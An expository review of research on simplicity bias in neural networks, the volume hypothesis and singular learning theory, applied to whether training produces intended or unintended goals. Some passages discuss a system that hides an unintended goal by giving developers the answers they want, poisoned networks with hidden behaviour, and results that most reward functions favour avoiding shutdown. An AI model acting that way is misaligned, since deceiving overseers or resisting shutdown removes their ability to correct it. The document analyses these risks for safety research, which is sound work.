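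The bound holds because probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so at most 2²⁰ functions can have a probability of 2⁻²⁰ or more. We could list these functions in order and pick one out by its position, which takes about 20 bits. Reconstructing the function also requires a description of the network, but that is short for standard designs and the same for every function. So a function with a probability of 2⁻²⁰ can't need much more than 20 bits to describe, which means a function that needs 100 bits must be less probable.

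But the bound only sets an upper limit on each function's probability. It would still hold if all functions were equally likely, since 2¹²⁸ functions with a probability of 2^(−128) each can all have descriptions of about 128 bits. Valle Pérez and colleagues say the argument doesn't prove that a map is biased, only that any strong bias must be towards simplicity. The rigorous version also uses Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute in general, so researchers have to use an estimate and check whether the prediction still holds.

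### Networks with seven inputs

They checked it on networks with seven binary inputs and one binary output. There are 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations of input values, so we can write each function as a string of 128 bits, and there are 2¹²⁸ functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The network had two hidden layers of 40 ReLUs and could compute almost all of them. They chose its parameters at random, recorded which function it computed and repeated this 10⁸ times (10¹⁰ times in one run). They measured each function's complexity with a Lempel-Ziv method, which looks for repeated patterns in the string, as file compression does.

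Some functions came up many times, although if all functions were equally likely, the chance of seeing any function twice in 10⁸ samples would be about 1 in 7 × 10²². The probabilities closely followed Zipf's law, in which the nth most common function is 1/n times as likely as the most common one. The fitted curve gives the most common function a probability of about 1.1%. It also implies that probabilities range over 39 orders of magnitude, but this is mostly extrapolation, because 10¹⁰ samples are too few to measure probabilities much below 1 in 10¹⁰.

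All the common functions were simple. Drawing the parameters from a normal or uniform distribution, wide or narrow, made very little difference. This insensitivity resembles universality in random matrices.

That experiment couldn't show that the bias makes trained networks generalise, because some other property of the networks might be responsible. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) varied the bias by replacing the ReLUs with tanh units, whose output levels off at −1 and 1, and changing the size of the initial weights. When these weights are small, the tanh networks strongly favour simple functions. Larger weights push the units towards their limits, and over many layers a small change in the input can completely change the output. The bias then weakens. In ReLU networks, larger weights barely change the bias.

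Mingard and colleagues trained ten-layer tanh networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions (2⁶⁴) fit the training half. A learner that picked one of these at random did no better than chance. Networks with small initial weights did well when the target function was simple. Networks whose initial weights had eight times the standard deviation still fitted the training half perfectly but did much worse on the test half. Every learner did badly on very complex targets.

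The same change also made networks worse at recognising handwritten digits and photographs. Changing the initial weights may also affect the path gradient descent takes, which is separate from how many parameter settings give each function. But these results are hard to explain if simplicity bias plays no part.

### How the count cancels

The networks with large initial weights were still biased towards simplicity. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function in these networks, but complex functions outnumber simple ones by an even larger factor.

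There are 2^*K* strings of *K* bits, so there are roughly 2^*K* functions whose shortest description has *K* bits. If each of them has a probability proportional to 2^(−*K*), the total for complexity *K* is

> 2^*K* × 2^(−*K*) = 1

and every level of complexity gets the same share. The networks with small initial weights behaved almost exactly like this. Simple functions were individually likely, complex ones were numerous, and a random network was about equally likely to land at any level.

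Suppose there are 2^*K* functions at each complexity level from *K* = 1 to *K* = 127, or about 2¹²⁸ in total. Suppose also that the right function has a complexity of 20 bits and that the training data give the answers for 64 of the 128 inputs. Counting the functions that fit the data gives odds of about 2⁶⁴ to 1 against the right one.

Now weight each function by 2^(−*K*):

1. A function that has nothing to do with the right one matches all 64 training answers with a probability of 2^(−64).
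2. The functions at each level have a total weight of 1, so those that fit by luck have a total weight of about 2^(−64) per level.
3. There are 127 levels, so all the lucky fits together weigh about 2^(−57).
4. The right function weighs 2^(−20), so the odds are about 2³⁷ to 1 in its favour, or 140 billion to 1.

The table compares this with a count of functions and with a weaker bias, in which the weight falls half as fast with each extra bit.

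| | Equal weights | Weight 2^(−*K*) | Weight 2^(−*K*/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest functions compared with the most complex | Equally likely | 9 × 10³⁷ times as likely | 9 × 10¹⁸ times as likely |
| Chance of complexity 20 or less before training | 1 in 2 × 10³² | 16% | 1 in 10¹⁶ |
| Chance of complexity 108 or more before training | 99.9999% | 16% | 99.9% |
| Odds of the right function over lucky fits after training | 1 to 2 × 10¹⁹ | 140 billion to 1 | 1 to 2,500 |

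In the last column, each of the simplest functions is nine billion billion times as likely as each of the most complex, and the learner still fails. As complexity increases, the probability of each function has to fall almost as fast as the number of functions grows. Otherwise, complex functions are more likely in total because there are so many of them. That probably explains why the networks with large initial weights did so badly.

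In the odds formula, counting parameters instead of functions moves most of the selection ratio into the measure ratio. If we count functions in this example, we need a selection ratio of about 2¹⁰¹ to explain why the network learns the right one, whereas a selection ratio of 1 is enough if we weight each function by how many parameter settings produce it. This weighting is more useful only if gradient descent picks parameters roughly in proportion to their volume.

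*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) makes the related point that when the target is simple, a learner could find a fit after relatively few random guesses. A function with probability 2^(−20) should turn up about once in every million random parameter settings. Guessing functions directly would take about 2⁶⁴ attempts to find one that fits the 64 training answers.

The cancellation also explains why extra parameters needn't hurt. Once a network can compute all the functions, making it larger adds ways to compute each one, and Valle Pérez and colleagues expect the probabilities to change little. This answers the parody's claim about wider networks but doesn't explain why they often do better.

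Besides the lucky fits, there are functions that differ from the right one on exactly one of the 64 test inputs. Suppose it takes 4 extra bits to say that there is an exception and 6 to say where. Each of these 64 functions then weighs 2^(−30), so together they weigh 2^(−24), or one-sixteenth as much as the right function. Having 64 places to put the exception offsets the 6 bits needed to say where it is, so only the other 4 bits reduce the combined weight. We should therefore expect a learner like this to be right about nearly all new inputs, but not necessarily every one.

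### Architecture sets the preferred complexity

Not all neural networks have a simplicity bias. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) gave many kinds of network random weights, fed each one a grid of points and drew its outputs as a greyscale picture. They measured the picture's complexity in three ways, including how well it compressed and how rapidly it varied from place to place.

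Almost every random ReLU network produced a smooth, simple picture, however deep the network was and however large its weights. Networks with tanh or sine units produced much more complicated pictures as their depth or weights increased. A network's width did not affect how complex its picture was. Residual connections, which let a signal skip past a layer, made the pictures simpler for every kind of network. Multiplying internal signals together, as the attention layers in language models do, made them more complex.

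The researchers also built a network out of sine waves with no bias toward low or high frequencies. With random weights, it produced images that looked like static. Gradient descent could train it, but it was useless in practice.

A preference for simple functions also doesn't always help a network generalise. In one task, the network received a list of whole numbers, and the right answer depended on the remainder after dividing their sum by 10, 7 or 4. Smaller divisors make the answer change more often as the sum rises. ReLU networks learned the rule only for 10. For 7 and 4, they could get every training example right and still fail on new ones. Some networks with other units learned all three versions after Teney and colleagues shifted them towards the right level of complexity.

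Networks generalise when the complexity of the functions they tend to learn suits the task, so the seven-input experiments don't show that any large network will find the pattern in its data. Researchers have spent decades keeping the designs that work on real data. Language models seem to get the same kind of bias from their components. Even before training, GPT-2 tended to produce simple, repetitive sequences, and changing the type of unit made these more or less complex.

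There is also some doubt about how closely any of this matches the universal prior. In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Musat (2026) studied looped networks, which apply the same layer repeatedly and can run any program. He proved that the smallest total size of the weights needed to compute a function grows in proportion to *K* ÷ log *K* when *K*, the function's Kolmogorov complexity, is large. This supports Hubinger, since developers often penalise large weights.

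But the proof concerns the best possible network for each function, not a typical one. Musat found that as looped networks with independent random weights grow larger, either almost none of them have small weights overall, or almost all of them never produce any output. In the second case, the random networks are nothing like the universal prior. In the first case, nobody knows yet whether they resemble it.

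*Solomonoff induction* (2026) goes further and argues that comparing networks to the universal prior isn't very useful or even meaningful. Any method of prediction favours hypotheses with short descriptions in some language, so every method has some kind of simplicity bias. Belrose and Pope similarly complain that "simple" can become just another word for "likely".

The Lempel-Ziv measure existed decades before these experiments, and several other measures gave similar results, so researchers don't appear to have chosen their measure of complexity to fit the results, which would be a serious problem. The claim that common functions compress well could have turned out false. The criticism has more force when someone goes from claiming that networks tend to learn functions that compress well to claiming that they tend to learn whatever seems simple to that person.

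### When two simple rules both fit

The cancellation removes the problem posed by the astronomical number of functions that fit the training data by luck, but it helps much less when two simple rules both fit. If one has a description of 20 bits and the other 25, the first gets 2⁵, or 32, times the weight of the second. But description lengths depend on the language, and another reasonable language could easily change or reverse a 5-bit difference. The bound doesn't settle which rule is more likely, because it only limits how likely each function can be. The probability of an individual function can also depend on how the random parameters are distributed, even though the overall pattern of probabilities barely does.

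Teney and colleagues tested such a case. They placed a band of colour beside each image of a handwritten digit and trained networks to predict a number that rose with both the digit and the strength of the colour. A network could succeed in training by using either the digit or the colour alone. They then tested the networks on images where only one of the two predicted the number.

Networks with the strongest preference for simplicity relied on the colour. When the researchers kept the training data the same but adjusted the units to favour somewhat more complex functions, the networks got better at using the digit, though too large an adjustment made them worse again. Counting all the functions that fit the data would not have helped predict which rule a network would learn, because both rules belong to the same tiny minority of those functions.

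Simplicity bias gives no special status to the rule a developer intended. It favoured recognising a colour over reading digits, even though a developer may think of reading digits as the obvious solution, because recognising a colour is easier to describe. It favours addition over memorising sums for the same reason.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued in the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay that counting and simplicity are two sides of the same argument. A description that leaves something open is shorter, and more possibilities fit it. The single exception in the earlier example works this way, because the total weight depends on the extra description length needed to say that there is an exception, not on where the exception goes.

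If Byrnes is right, the success of networks at addition doesn't refute the counting argument about goals. Networks learn to add rather than memorise because a memoriser has to store every training answer. A capable system with an unintended goal might not have to store anything extra, because it could work out which answers its developers want and give them for its own reasons. Its goal and the intended one would then both be fairly simple possibilities, as colour and the digit were.

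## Whether gradient descent follows volume in parameter space

Simple functions take up a large share of parameter space, but that only explains why trained networks generalise if gradient descent tends to end up in the larger regions. According to the volume hypothesis, it does, and this is the main reason networks generalise well.

The hypothesis makes two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that most of the parameter settings that fit the training data, by volume, also work on new data. The second is that gradient descent reaches different kinds of settings roughly in proportion to their volume. A count of parameter settings can predict a trained system's goals only if the second claim is roughly right.

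Nora Belrose, who co-wrote the essay against counting arguments, has also found some evidence for the volume hypothesis. The two positions are compatible because the essay objects to treating every function or goal as equally likely just because we don't know which one training will produce, whereas the volume hypothesis is a testable claim about what training does.

### The strong form and the basin form

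Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, distinguish several versions of the hypothesis. The strong form says that training samples from the Bayesian posterior. Here the prior is the distribution from which developers draw a network's initial parameters, usually a bell curve or an even spread. The posterior gives a parameter setting *θ* a probability density proportional to

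> *ρ*(*θ*) × exp(−*L*(*θ*))

where *ρ* is the prior density and *L* is the loss added up over the training examples. If two regions have the same loss throughout, their odds are just the ratio of their sizes under the prior. In the odds formula, the selection ratio would be exactly 1.

Scherlis and Belrose think the strong form is probably false for real networks. A two-parameter example shows one reason. Suppose the loss is (*x*² + 4*y*²) ÷ 2, a bowl steeper in the *y* direction, and the starting points are spread equally in both directions. Gradient descent with very small steps shrinks *x* by a factor of e^(−*t*) after time *t*, and *y* by e^(−4*t*). The cloud of points is about 20 times as long as it is wide at *t* = 1, and about 400 times at *t* = 2. With plenty of data, the posterior would be only about twice as long as it is wide.

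Random noise could correct this. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) points out that SGD would sample the posterior if the noise from its random batches had the right strength, stayed constant and was equally strong in every direction. In practice, the noise is stronger in steeper directions. Programmers can add suitable noise, but the network would then take unrealistically long to explore the posterior.

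The basin form is weaker. It requires only that gradient descent end up in each low-loss region with probability proportional to the region's size under the prior, even if it favours some points within the region more than the prior does. That would be enough to predict goals if all the networks in a region had the same goals.

However, it isn't obvious why even the totals should match. Gradient descent doesn't preserve volume. Like a pendulum with friction, it can bring many different starting points to the same end point. The chance of ending in a region is therefore the prior probability of all the starting points that lead there, which may differ from the prior probability of the region itself.

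Suppose starting points are spread evenly along a line 12 units long with two flat-bottomed valleys. Valley A has a floor 1 unit long, and gradient descent reaches it from 9 units of the line. Valley B has a floor 2 units long, and gradient descent reaches it from the other 3 units. Comparing the floors gives odds of 2 to 1 in favour of B, but gradient descent ends in A three times as often as in B. The selection ratio in favour of A is therefore 3 divided by 1/2, which is 6.

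Scherlis and Belrose also write the odds as a volume ratio times a density ratio, and then take logarithms. Before the first training step the density ratio is 1, because the parameters are drawn from the prior. In the most cautious version of their hypothesis, the volume term is still larger than the density term when training ends. The valleys are a counterexample even to this version, since volume contributes 1 bit towards B and selection contributes about 2.6 bits towards A.

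In a real network, a large flat region might well have a large catchment too, so the hypothesis is plausible. But whether it is true depends on the shape of the whole loss landscape, which nobody can map for a network with millions of parameters.

### Guess and check

"Guess and check" is a way of training a network without gradient descent:

1. Draw all the parameters at random from the prior.
2. Test the network on the training examples.
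3. If it gets them all right, keep it. Otherwise, throw it away and draw again.

The networks this method keeps are a fair sample of all networks that fit the training data, so any systematic difference between them and networks trained by SGD must come from SGD. The method is extremely slow. A random function gets 16 yes-or-no examples right about once in 65,000 attempts, and 32 about once in 4 billion. Simplicity bias changes these odds, but the number of attempts needed still rises exponentially with the number of examples.

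Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, avoided this computation by estimating how often random sampling would produce a given function. Their estimate used a mathematical model of networks that is exact only for infinitely wide ones. For comparison, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks per experiment, stopping each one once it got every training example right, and counted how often each function appeared. They treated two networks as the same function if they gave the same answers on a test set.

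The two sets of probabilities agreed closely across several kinds of network, on both images and film reviews, and for several variants of SGD. Mingard and colleagues concluded that SGD behaves approximately like a Bayesian sampler, with smaller differences that depend on settings such as batch size.

This is probably the best evidence for the strong form, but it's less precise than it looks. The posterior probabilities of functions that fit the data can span hundreds of orders of magnitude. On a graph with that range, an error of a factor of 1,000 is barely visible, yet it would turn odds of 100 to 1 into 1 to 10. Comparing two solutions, such as an intended goal and an unintended one, might require much more accuracy than the correlation provides.

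In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) trained networks by guess and check and other gradient-free methods. With small training sets, these methods got about as many test examples right as SGD did. The team also trained "poisoned" networks, which in one demonstration in their slides, *Loss Landscapes are all you need* (2023), fitted 11 training examples but failed on five test examples. Ordinary SGD didn't find such solutions, and the team attributed this to the very small volume they take up.

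In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) traced the close match between SGD and guess and check to a poor choice of initial weights. They trained 2,000 small networks with each method to tell handwritten zeros from sevens, using 16 training examples. When the initial weights were spread evenly between −1 and 1, as in Chiang and colleagues' experiments, SGD got 83.6% of test images right and guess and check got 82.8%. With the smaller initial weights that developers normally use, SGD got 96.3%.

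Large starting weights make a network's outputs very large, so its loss is already close to zero once it gets every training example right. The gradients are then tiny and SGD practically stops. With smaller starting weights, SGD can keep improving the network after that point. Guess and check isn't affected, because scaling all the weights in a layer of these networks changes the size of the outputs but not which answer scores highest.

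With standard settings, the guess-and-check networks made nearly five times as many mistakes as the SGD networks. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess and check had found, which already fitted all the training data. In almost all cases, SGD moved to a better solution. The best networks must therefore occupy only a small part of the volume that fits the data, at least for training sets this small.

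Peleg and Hein also changed the size of the networks, which helped separate SGD's contribution from the architecture's. Wider networks did better with SGD but hardly any better with guess and check, so they attribute that improvement to SGD. Deeper networks did worse with guess and check but no better or worse with SGD, which suggests that the effect of depth comes from the architecture. But their largest training set had 32 examples, and they don't claim that depth is harmful with more data.

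### Measuring volume with a random walk

In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko used a method from statistical physics to handle larger training sets. They studied networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1. Their base model has 75,958 weights, so it has 2^75,958 possible settings. They wanted to know how many of these settings get every training example right and also reach a given accuracy on test images, a count that physicists call a density of states.

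They estimated it with the Wang-Landau algorithm, a random walk that gradually learns to avoid common states:

1. Start by guessing that every combination of training and test accuracy has the same number of settings.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and measure the new accuracies.
3. Always accept the change if the current estimate says the new combination is rarer than the old one. If it says the new combination is ten times as common, accept with a probability of one in ten.
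4. Raise the estimate for wherever the walk now is, which discourages it from coming back.
5. Once the walk has visited all the combinations about equally often, continue with smaller adjustments, and stop when they are tiny.

If the estimates are right, the walk spends equal time on each combination, because its bias against common combinations exactly cancels the effect of their size. The team split the work among several walkers and looked only at networks close to a perfect fit, and the longest run still took 645 hours.

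Random sampling would almost always produce a network near the peak of the resulting curve. The table compares the accuracy at that peak with the accuracy gradient descent reaches, for the base model on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits.

| Training examples | Random sampling | Gradient descent | Gap, in percentage points | Mistakes by random sampling for each one by gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
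| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |

The gap shrinks by more than half. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, it falls from 27.1 points to 9.1. The decline isn't always steady. For a deeper model on MNIST, the gap falls from 25.7 points to 8.3 and then rises to 12.6. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce, and that volume matters more as the amount of data grows.

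That conclusion may overstate the role of volume. The last column shows that gradient descent's relative advantage grew on MNIST, although on Fashion-MNIST the same ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. The gap in points would also tend to shrink even if volume had no effect on gradient descent, because when networks fit more training data, their predictions on similar images differ less.

A smaller gap also doesn't mean the selection ratio is closer to 1. The team found that the density falls off faster on either side of the peak as the training set grows, so a network 13.5 points above a narrow peak can be a rarer kind of fit than one 30 points above a broad peak. The walk didn't measure the density that far from the peak, so we don't know how much rarer.

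Other results are more favourable to the hypothesis. In *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, Zhang (2022) applied a Wang-Landau method to a small network that separates two spirals of points, and found that the largest group of settings that fit the data had very high test accuracy. In *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended this to four tasks with ordinary continuous weights. At low training loss, the settings that filled the most volume generally did better on new data than networks trained by SGD.

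Pakman and colleagues suggest that these results differ from Peleg and Hein's because Yang and colleagues used more training data. Network width also seems to matter, because the high-volume settings had a greater advantage in narrower networks, and in one task the advantage disappeared once the networks were wide enough.

The favourable results support the claim about volumes in parameter space more than the claim that training follows them. If typical fits do better than the ones SGD finds, then SGD isn't finding typical fits.

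Networks that do equally well on a test can still differ in other ways, depending on how they were selected. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compares two kinds of network that had both learned modular arithmetic, one sampled according to volume and the other trained with AdamW, a popular variant of gradient descent. Both kinds were then trained to memorise some new, noisy data. Afterwards, the networks sampled by volume still got about 95% of the original test right, while those trained with AdamW fell to about 75%.

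### Proofs for wide and deep networks

Mathematicians have proved that the claim about sizes is true for some networks and false for others. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a neural network. The task is to recover a hidden grid of numbers from a few weighted sums of its entries.

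In the experiments, the grid had 25 entries and the learner saw 15 sums, too few to determine 25 unrelated numbers. But the hidden grid had rank one, meaning all its rows were multiples of a single row, so nine numbers were enough to describe it. The learner represented the grid as a product of several matrices. The number of matrices is the network's depth, and the size of the dimension they share is its width.

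As the width grows, guess and check eventually does no better than drawing one set of weights and ignoring the data. In a very wide network, random weights make the 25 entries behave like independent draws from a bell curve, so matching the 15 sums provides no information about the remaining ten dimensions. Gradient descent can still recover the grid, as other researchers had already proved for a network of depth two with suitable measurements and a small random start. In this case, volume doesn't explain why gradient descent works.

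Increasing the depth has the opposite effect. A product of many random matrices tends to stretch one direction far more than the others, so the product is nearly rank one after rescaling. Most deep networks that match the sums therefore have the right structure, and guess and check becomes almost perfect.

These theorems have narrow assumptions. The width result requires that reversing the sign of a unit's input reverse the sign of its output, which rules out ReLUs. It also assumes that how closely the network must fit the data stays fixed as the width grows. The depth result covers only linear networks with a rank-one target.

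In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) proved a more favourable result for ReLU networks with continuous weights. If a small network can explain the data and there are enough training examples, then most large networks that fit all the examples also generalise. The idea is that a large network can contain a small one in a huge number of ways.

Suppose the small network is 10 units wide and the large one is 1,000 units wide, with 10 layers. The large network has a million weights between each pair of adjacent layers. To copy the small network, we only need to fix the 10 × 1,000 weights that lead into 10 chosen units, setting those from unused units close to zero. The other 990,000 can take any value. Over 10 layers, about 100,000 of the 10 million weights are fixed.

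If fixing each weight accurately enough takes 10 bits, copies of the small network make up about 2^(−1,000,000) of parameter space. A bad network, meaning one that is wrong on more than 1% of inputs, gets all *n* random training examples right with a probability below 0.99^*n*, or about 2^(−0.0145*n*). With 80 million examples, the bad networks that get every example right make up less than 2^(−1,159,000) of the space. Good networks therefore take up more than 2^159,000 times as much of the space as these bad ones.

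The figures are only illustrative, but this counting argument works because it counts the right things and includes the constraint from the data. The guarantee is weak, however. Here it doesn't apply below about 69 million examples, although networks often generalise with fewer examples than parameters. The number of fixed weights also grows with the width, so if the amount of data stays the same, the guarantee disappears for very wide networks and therefore doesn't conflict with Alexander and colleagues' theorem.

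Both papers compare volumes of networks that fit the data. Neither shows that gradient descent chooses a kind of network because of its volume.

### The volume around a trained network

Another approach starts from a trained network and measures how far its parameters can move before its behaviour changes. Scherlis and Belrose call the size of the region within which they can move the network's local volume. They measure changes in behaviour with the KL divergence, which compares two sets of predicted probabilities and is zero when they are identical. They usually allow a divergence of up to 0.01 nats, where a nat is about 1.44 bits.

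Scherlis and Belrose pick a random direction, find the distance *r* at which the network reaches the limit, and repeat. In *n* dimensions, the volume is proportional to the average of *r*^*n*. With 31 million parameters, a direction in which *r* is 1% larger than in another contributes about 10^134,000 times as much to the average. Nearly all the volume lies in rare directions that a random sample misses, so a simple estimate is usually far too low. They improve the estimate by sampling more often in directions that look flat, but they don't know how close the result is to the true volume.

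The choice of measure matters here too. Multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 can leave a ReLU network's behaviour unchanged, and some weights don't affect its outputs on the test data. The set of parameters that produce a given behaviour can therefore have infinite ordinary volume. Scherlis and Belrose instead measure the set's probability under the distribution from which the initial parameters are drawn. This probability is always finite, and training starts from a sample of the same distribution.

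For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate that the chance of drawing a network from this neighbourhood at random is about one in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸). That is 1.2 billion bits, or about 39 per parameter. We can't tell from this estimate whether gradient descent follows volume, because every other useful language model might be just as improbable. To find out, we'd have to compare the volumes of different solutions.

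Scherlis and Belrose trained image classifiers with 3.4 million parameters and found that poisoned networks, which were trained to do badly on held-out images, had smaller local volumes than ordinary ones. The difference appeared even when they measured behaviour only on training images that both kinds of network classified equally well. They hope similar measurements could one day help detect hidden behaviour.

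*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) found the same pattern on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Adding wrongly labelled examples equal to only about 3% of the training set noticeably reduced the solutions' volume. This fits the volume hypothesis, but poisoned networks are an easy test of it. They have to store wrong answers as well as right ones, so we'd expect them to need more precise parameters. A network with an unintended goal might not have to store anything comparable.

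Fan and colleagues' other comparison used only correct labels. They trained networks on 1%, 10% and 100% of MNIST, then measured the volume of each solution, requiring only a good fit to the 600 images in the smallest set. All three kinds of solution fit those images. The solutions from the full dataset were by far the best at recognising new digits, but they had the smallest volume. Training on only the 600 images always produced solutions that had larger volumes and were worse at recognising new digits.

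So in this case training seems to follow volume, and it reaches a worse solution because worse solutions take up more volume. More data helps because it shrinks the volume of poor solutions faster than the volume of good ones. Which solution has the most volume can depend entirely on which examples developers include, and the intended solution might have the most only after they add examples that distinguish it from the others.

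The pattern failed in two tasks, one with points on a spiral and the other with modular arithmetic, where training sometimes found solutions with less volume than the alternatives. Fan and colleagues suggest that there may be many small solutions of the same kind, whose combined volume is large. That is possible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because nobody can count all the solutions of a given kind.

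Even a huge difference in volume wouldn't be enough to determine which solution training finds, because a small bias in gradient descent can compound across parameters. If gradient descent favoured one solution over another by just 1% per parameter, the total bias would be a factor of 10^134,000 in a network the size of Pythia 31M.

### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes how the volume of a region changes as we demand a lower loss. Let *V*(*c*) be the volume of parameter settings near a solution whose loss, averaged over the data, is within *c* of the lowest value there. When *c* is small,

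> *V*(*c*) ~ *c*^*λ*

up to factors that change more slowly. The exponent *λ* is the local learning coefficient, and a smaller value means that the volume shrinks less as we become stricter.

Two examples show what *λ* measures. If the loss is *x*² + *y*², the parameter settings whose loss is within *c* of the minimum form a disc with area π*c*, so *λ* = 1. If the loss is *x*² and *y* has no effect, they form a strip with width 2√*c*, so *λ* = 1/2. Making *c* 100 times smaller shrinks the disc's area by a factor of 100 but the strip's width by only a factor of 10. A loss that rises quadratically in all *N* dimensions has *λ* = *N*/2. Neural networks often have directions in which the parameters can change without affecting the loss, which lowers *λ*.

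This gives an estimate of how much posterior probability a region receives. With *n* training examples, the posterior multiplies the prior density by exp(−*n* × average loss). A setting whose loss is 1/*n* above the region's minimum loses a factor of e, and one that is 10/*n* above it loses a factor of about 22,000. So most of the probability comes from settings within about 1/*n* of the minimum, which have a volume of roughly (1/*n*)^*λ*. If the minimum average loss is *L*, the region's total weight is about exp(−*nL*) × *n*^(−*λ*). Taking the negative logarithm gives the free energy:

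> *F* ≈ *nL* + *λ* log *n*

The posterior puts more probability on the region with the lower free energy. A better fit lowers the first term, which scales with *n*, and a larger volume near the minimum lowers the second, which scales with log *n*. Because *n* grows much faster than log *n*, the region with the better fit has the lower free energy once *n* is large enough.

Suppose region A's *λ* is 10 lower than region B's, and region B's average loss is 0.001 lower than region A's. The two regions are equally likely when 0.001*n* = 10 log *n*, at about *n* = 117,000. The table leaves out smaller terms in the free energy.

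| Training examples | B's advantage from lower loss, in nats | A's advantage from lower *λ*, in nats | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 92.1 | 4.5 × 10³⁵ to 1 for A |
| 100,000 | 100 | 115.1 | 3.7 million to 1 for A |
| 117,000 | 117 | 116.7 | Roughly even |
| 130,000 | 130 | 117.8 | 210,000 to 1 for B |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 138.2 | 10³⁷⁴ to 1 for B |

With 100,000 examples, the odds are millions to one in favour of A, but increasing the data by 30%, to 130,000 examples, makes them hundreds of thousands to one in favour of B. A developer who tested small training runs might see only solutions of type A and have no warning of the change.

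If A and B fit the data equally well, there is no crossover. With a million examples, A's lower *λ* makes it 10⁶⁰ times as likely as B, and more data of the same kind increase this ratio. This case is troubling because an intended and an unintended goal can lead to the same behaviour in training. Under the strong form of the volume hypothesis, the result would depend on which goal leaves more freedom in the parameters, and developers could change it only by adding data on which the two goals lead to different behaviour or by changing the network or the prior.

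The calculation has limits even if we accept the strong form. The formula describes what happens as *n* becomes very large. Also, *λ* describes how fast a volume shrinks, not how large it was to begin with, so two regions with the same *λ* can have very different volumes. Scherlis and Belrose measure the volume itself partly for this reason. In their measurements of Pythia 31M, the volume shrank at about the rate we'd expect from an ordinary bowl, whereas studies of the local learning coefficient find much lower rates. They think the difference comes from using KL divergence instead of the training loss, or from their choice of prior.

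### Large models and reinforcement learning

The experiments that compare volumes with training most directly use either a few dozen examples or networks with fewer than 152,000 binary weights. They also compare networks that fit all the training data, but a large language model never predicts every next word correctly. Developers often stop training a language model while its loss is still falling, so it may be far from the kind of equilibrium that the Bayesian posterior describes.

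The optimiser also affects the result. Developers usually train large models with adaptive methods such as Adam, which adjust the step size separately for each parameter. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that these methods partly undo the architecture's bias towards simple functions, which might explain why they sometimes generalise worse than SGD. University of Oxford's *New Study Explains Why Neural Networks Prefer “Flatter” Solutions* describes research in which instabilities during training pushed gradient descent towards flatter regions. Flat regions tend to be large, so this bias could make training appear to follow volume even when volume isn't the cause.

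The order of events during training can also affect where it ends. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and only much later starts to get new ones right. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* compares this to a liquid that cools too fast and becomes a glass. Gradient-based optimisers can lower the loss so quickly that the network gets trapped in a solution that doesn't generalise, even though generalising solutions fill more of the low-loss volume.

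Path dependence isn't always strong. When Peleg and Hein started SGD from networks that already fitted the data, the final networks were about as good as those from an ordinary random start. But the networks were small and trained on 16 examples, and Peleg and Hein compared only their accuracy and how confidently they separated the two digits.

Large models are trained in several stages, which makes the path through parameter space more important. When fine-tuning starts, the model is already in one small region of that space, and a short run with small steps may never leave the surrounding area. In that case, the relevant prior is the distribution of models that the first stage produces. A goal that occupies an enormous volume elsewhere could still have almost no chance of appearing.

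Reinforcement learning departs further from the theory because the system's own behaviour determines its training data. In supervised learning, the examples are usually fixed, so every solution is scored on the same data, whereas a reinforcement learning system is only rewarded for what it tries.

Suppose a system can earn the same reward with either of two strategies. At first, it tries one once in every 100 attempts and the other once in every million. If its behaviour didn't change, over 100,000 attempts it would use the first about 1,000 times and have only about a 10% chance of using the second even once. In practice the gap will be wider, because each reward makes the first strategy more common. Even if the second strategy filled nearly all of the high-reward parameter space, training would still almost always produce the first.

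## Putting a measure on goals

To apply the odds formula to goals, we need to know how large the class of intended goals is compared with the class of unintended ones. These classes have no natural size, so someone has to choose a measure. One candidate uses the rewards a system might attach to different outcomes, another uses the length of each goal's description, and a third uses the share of possible networks that behave as if they had the goal.

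### Most reward functions

A reward function assigns a number to each state an agent could be in. An optimal agent acts to collect as much reward as it can over time. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves that in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open and avoid shutdown.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, explain the idea with the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can get either a cherry or an apple. Suppose an agent playing the game values these three outcomes at 10, 5 and 0, in some order:

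| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

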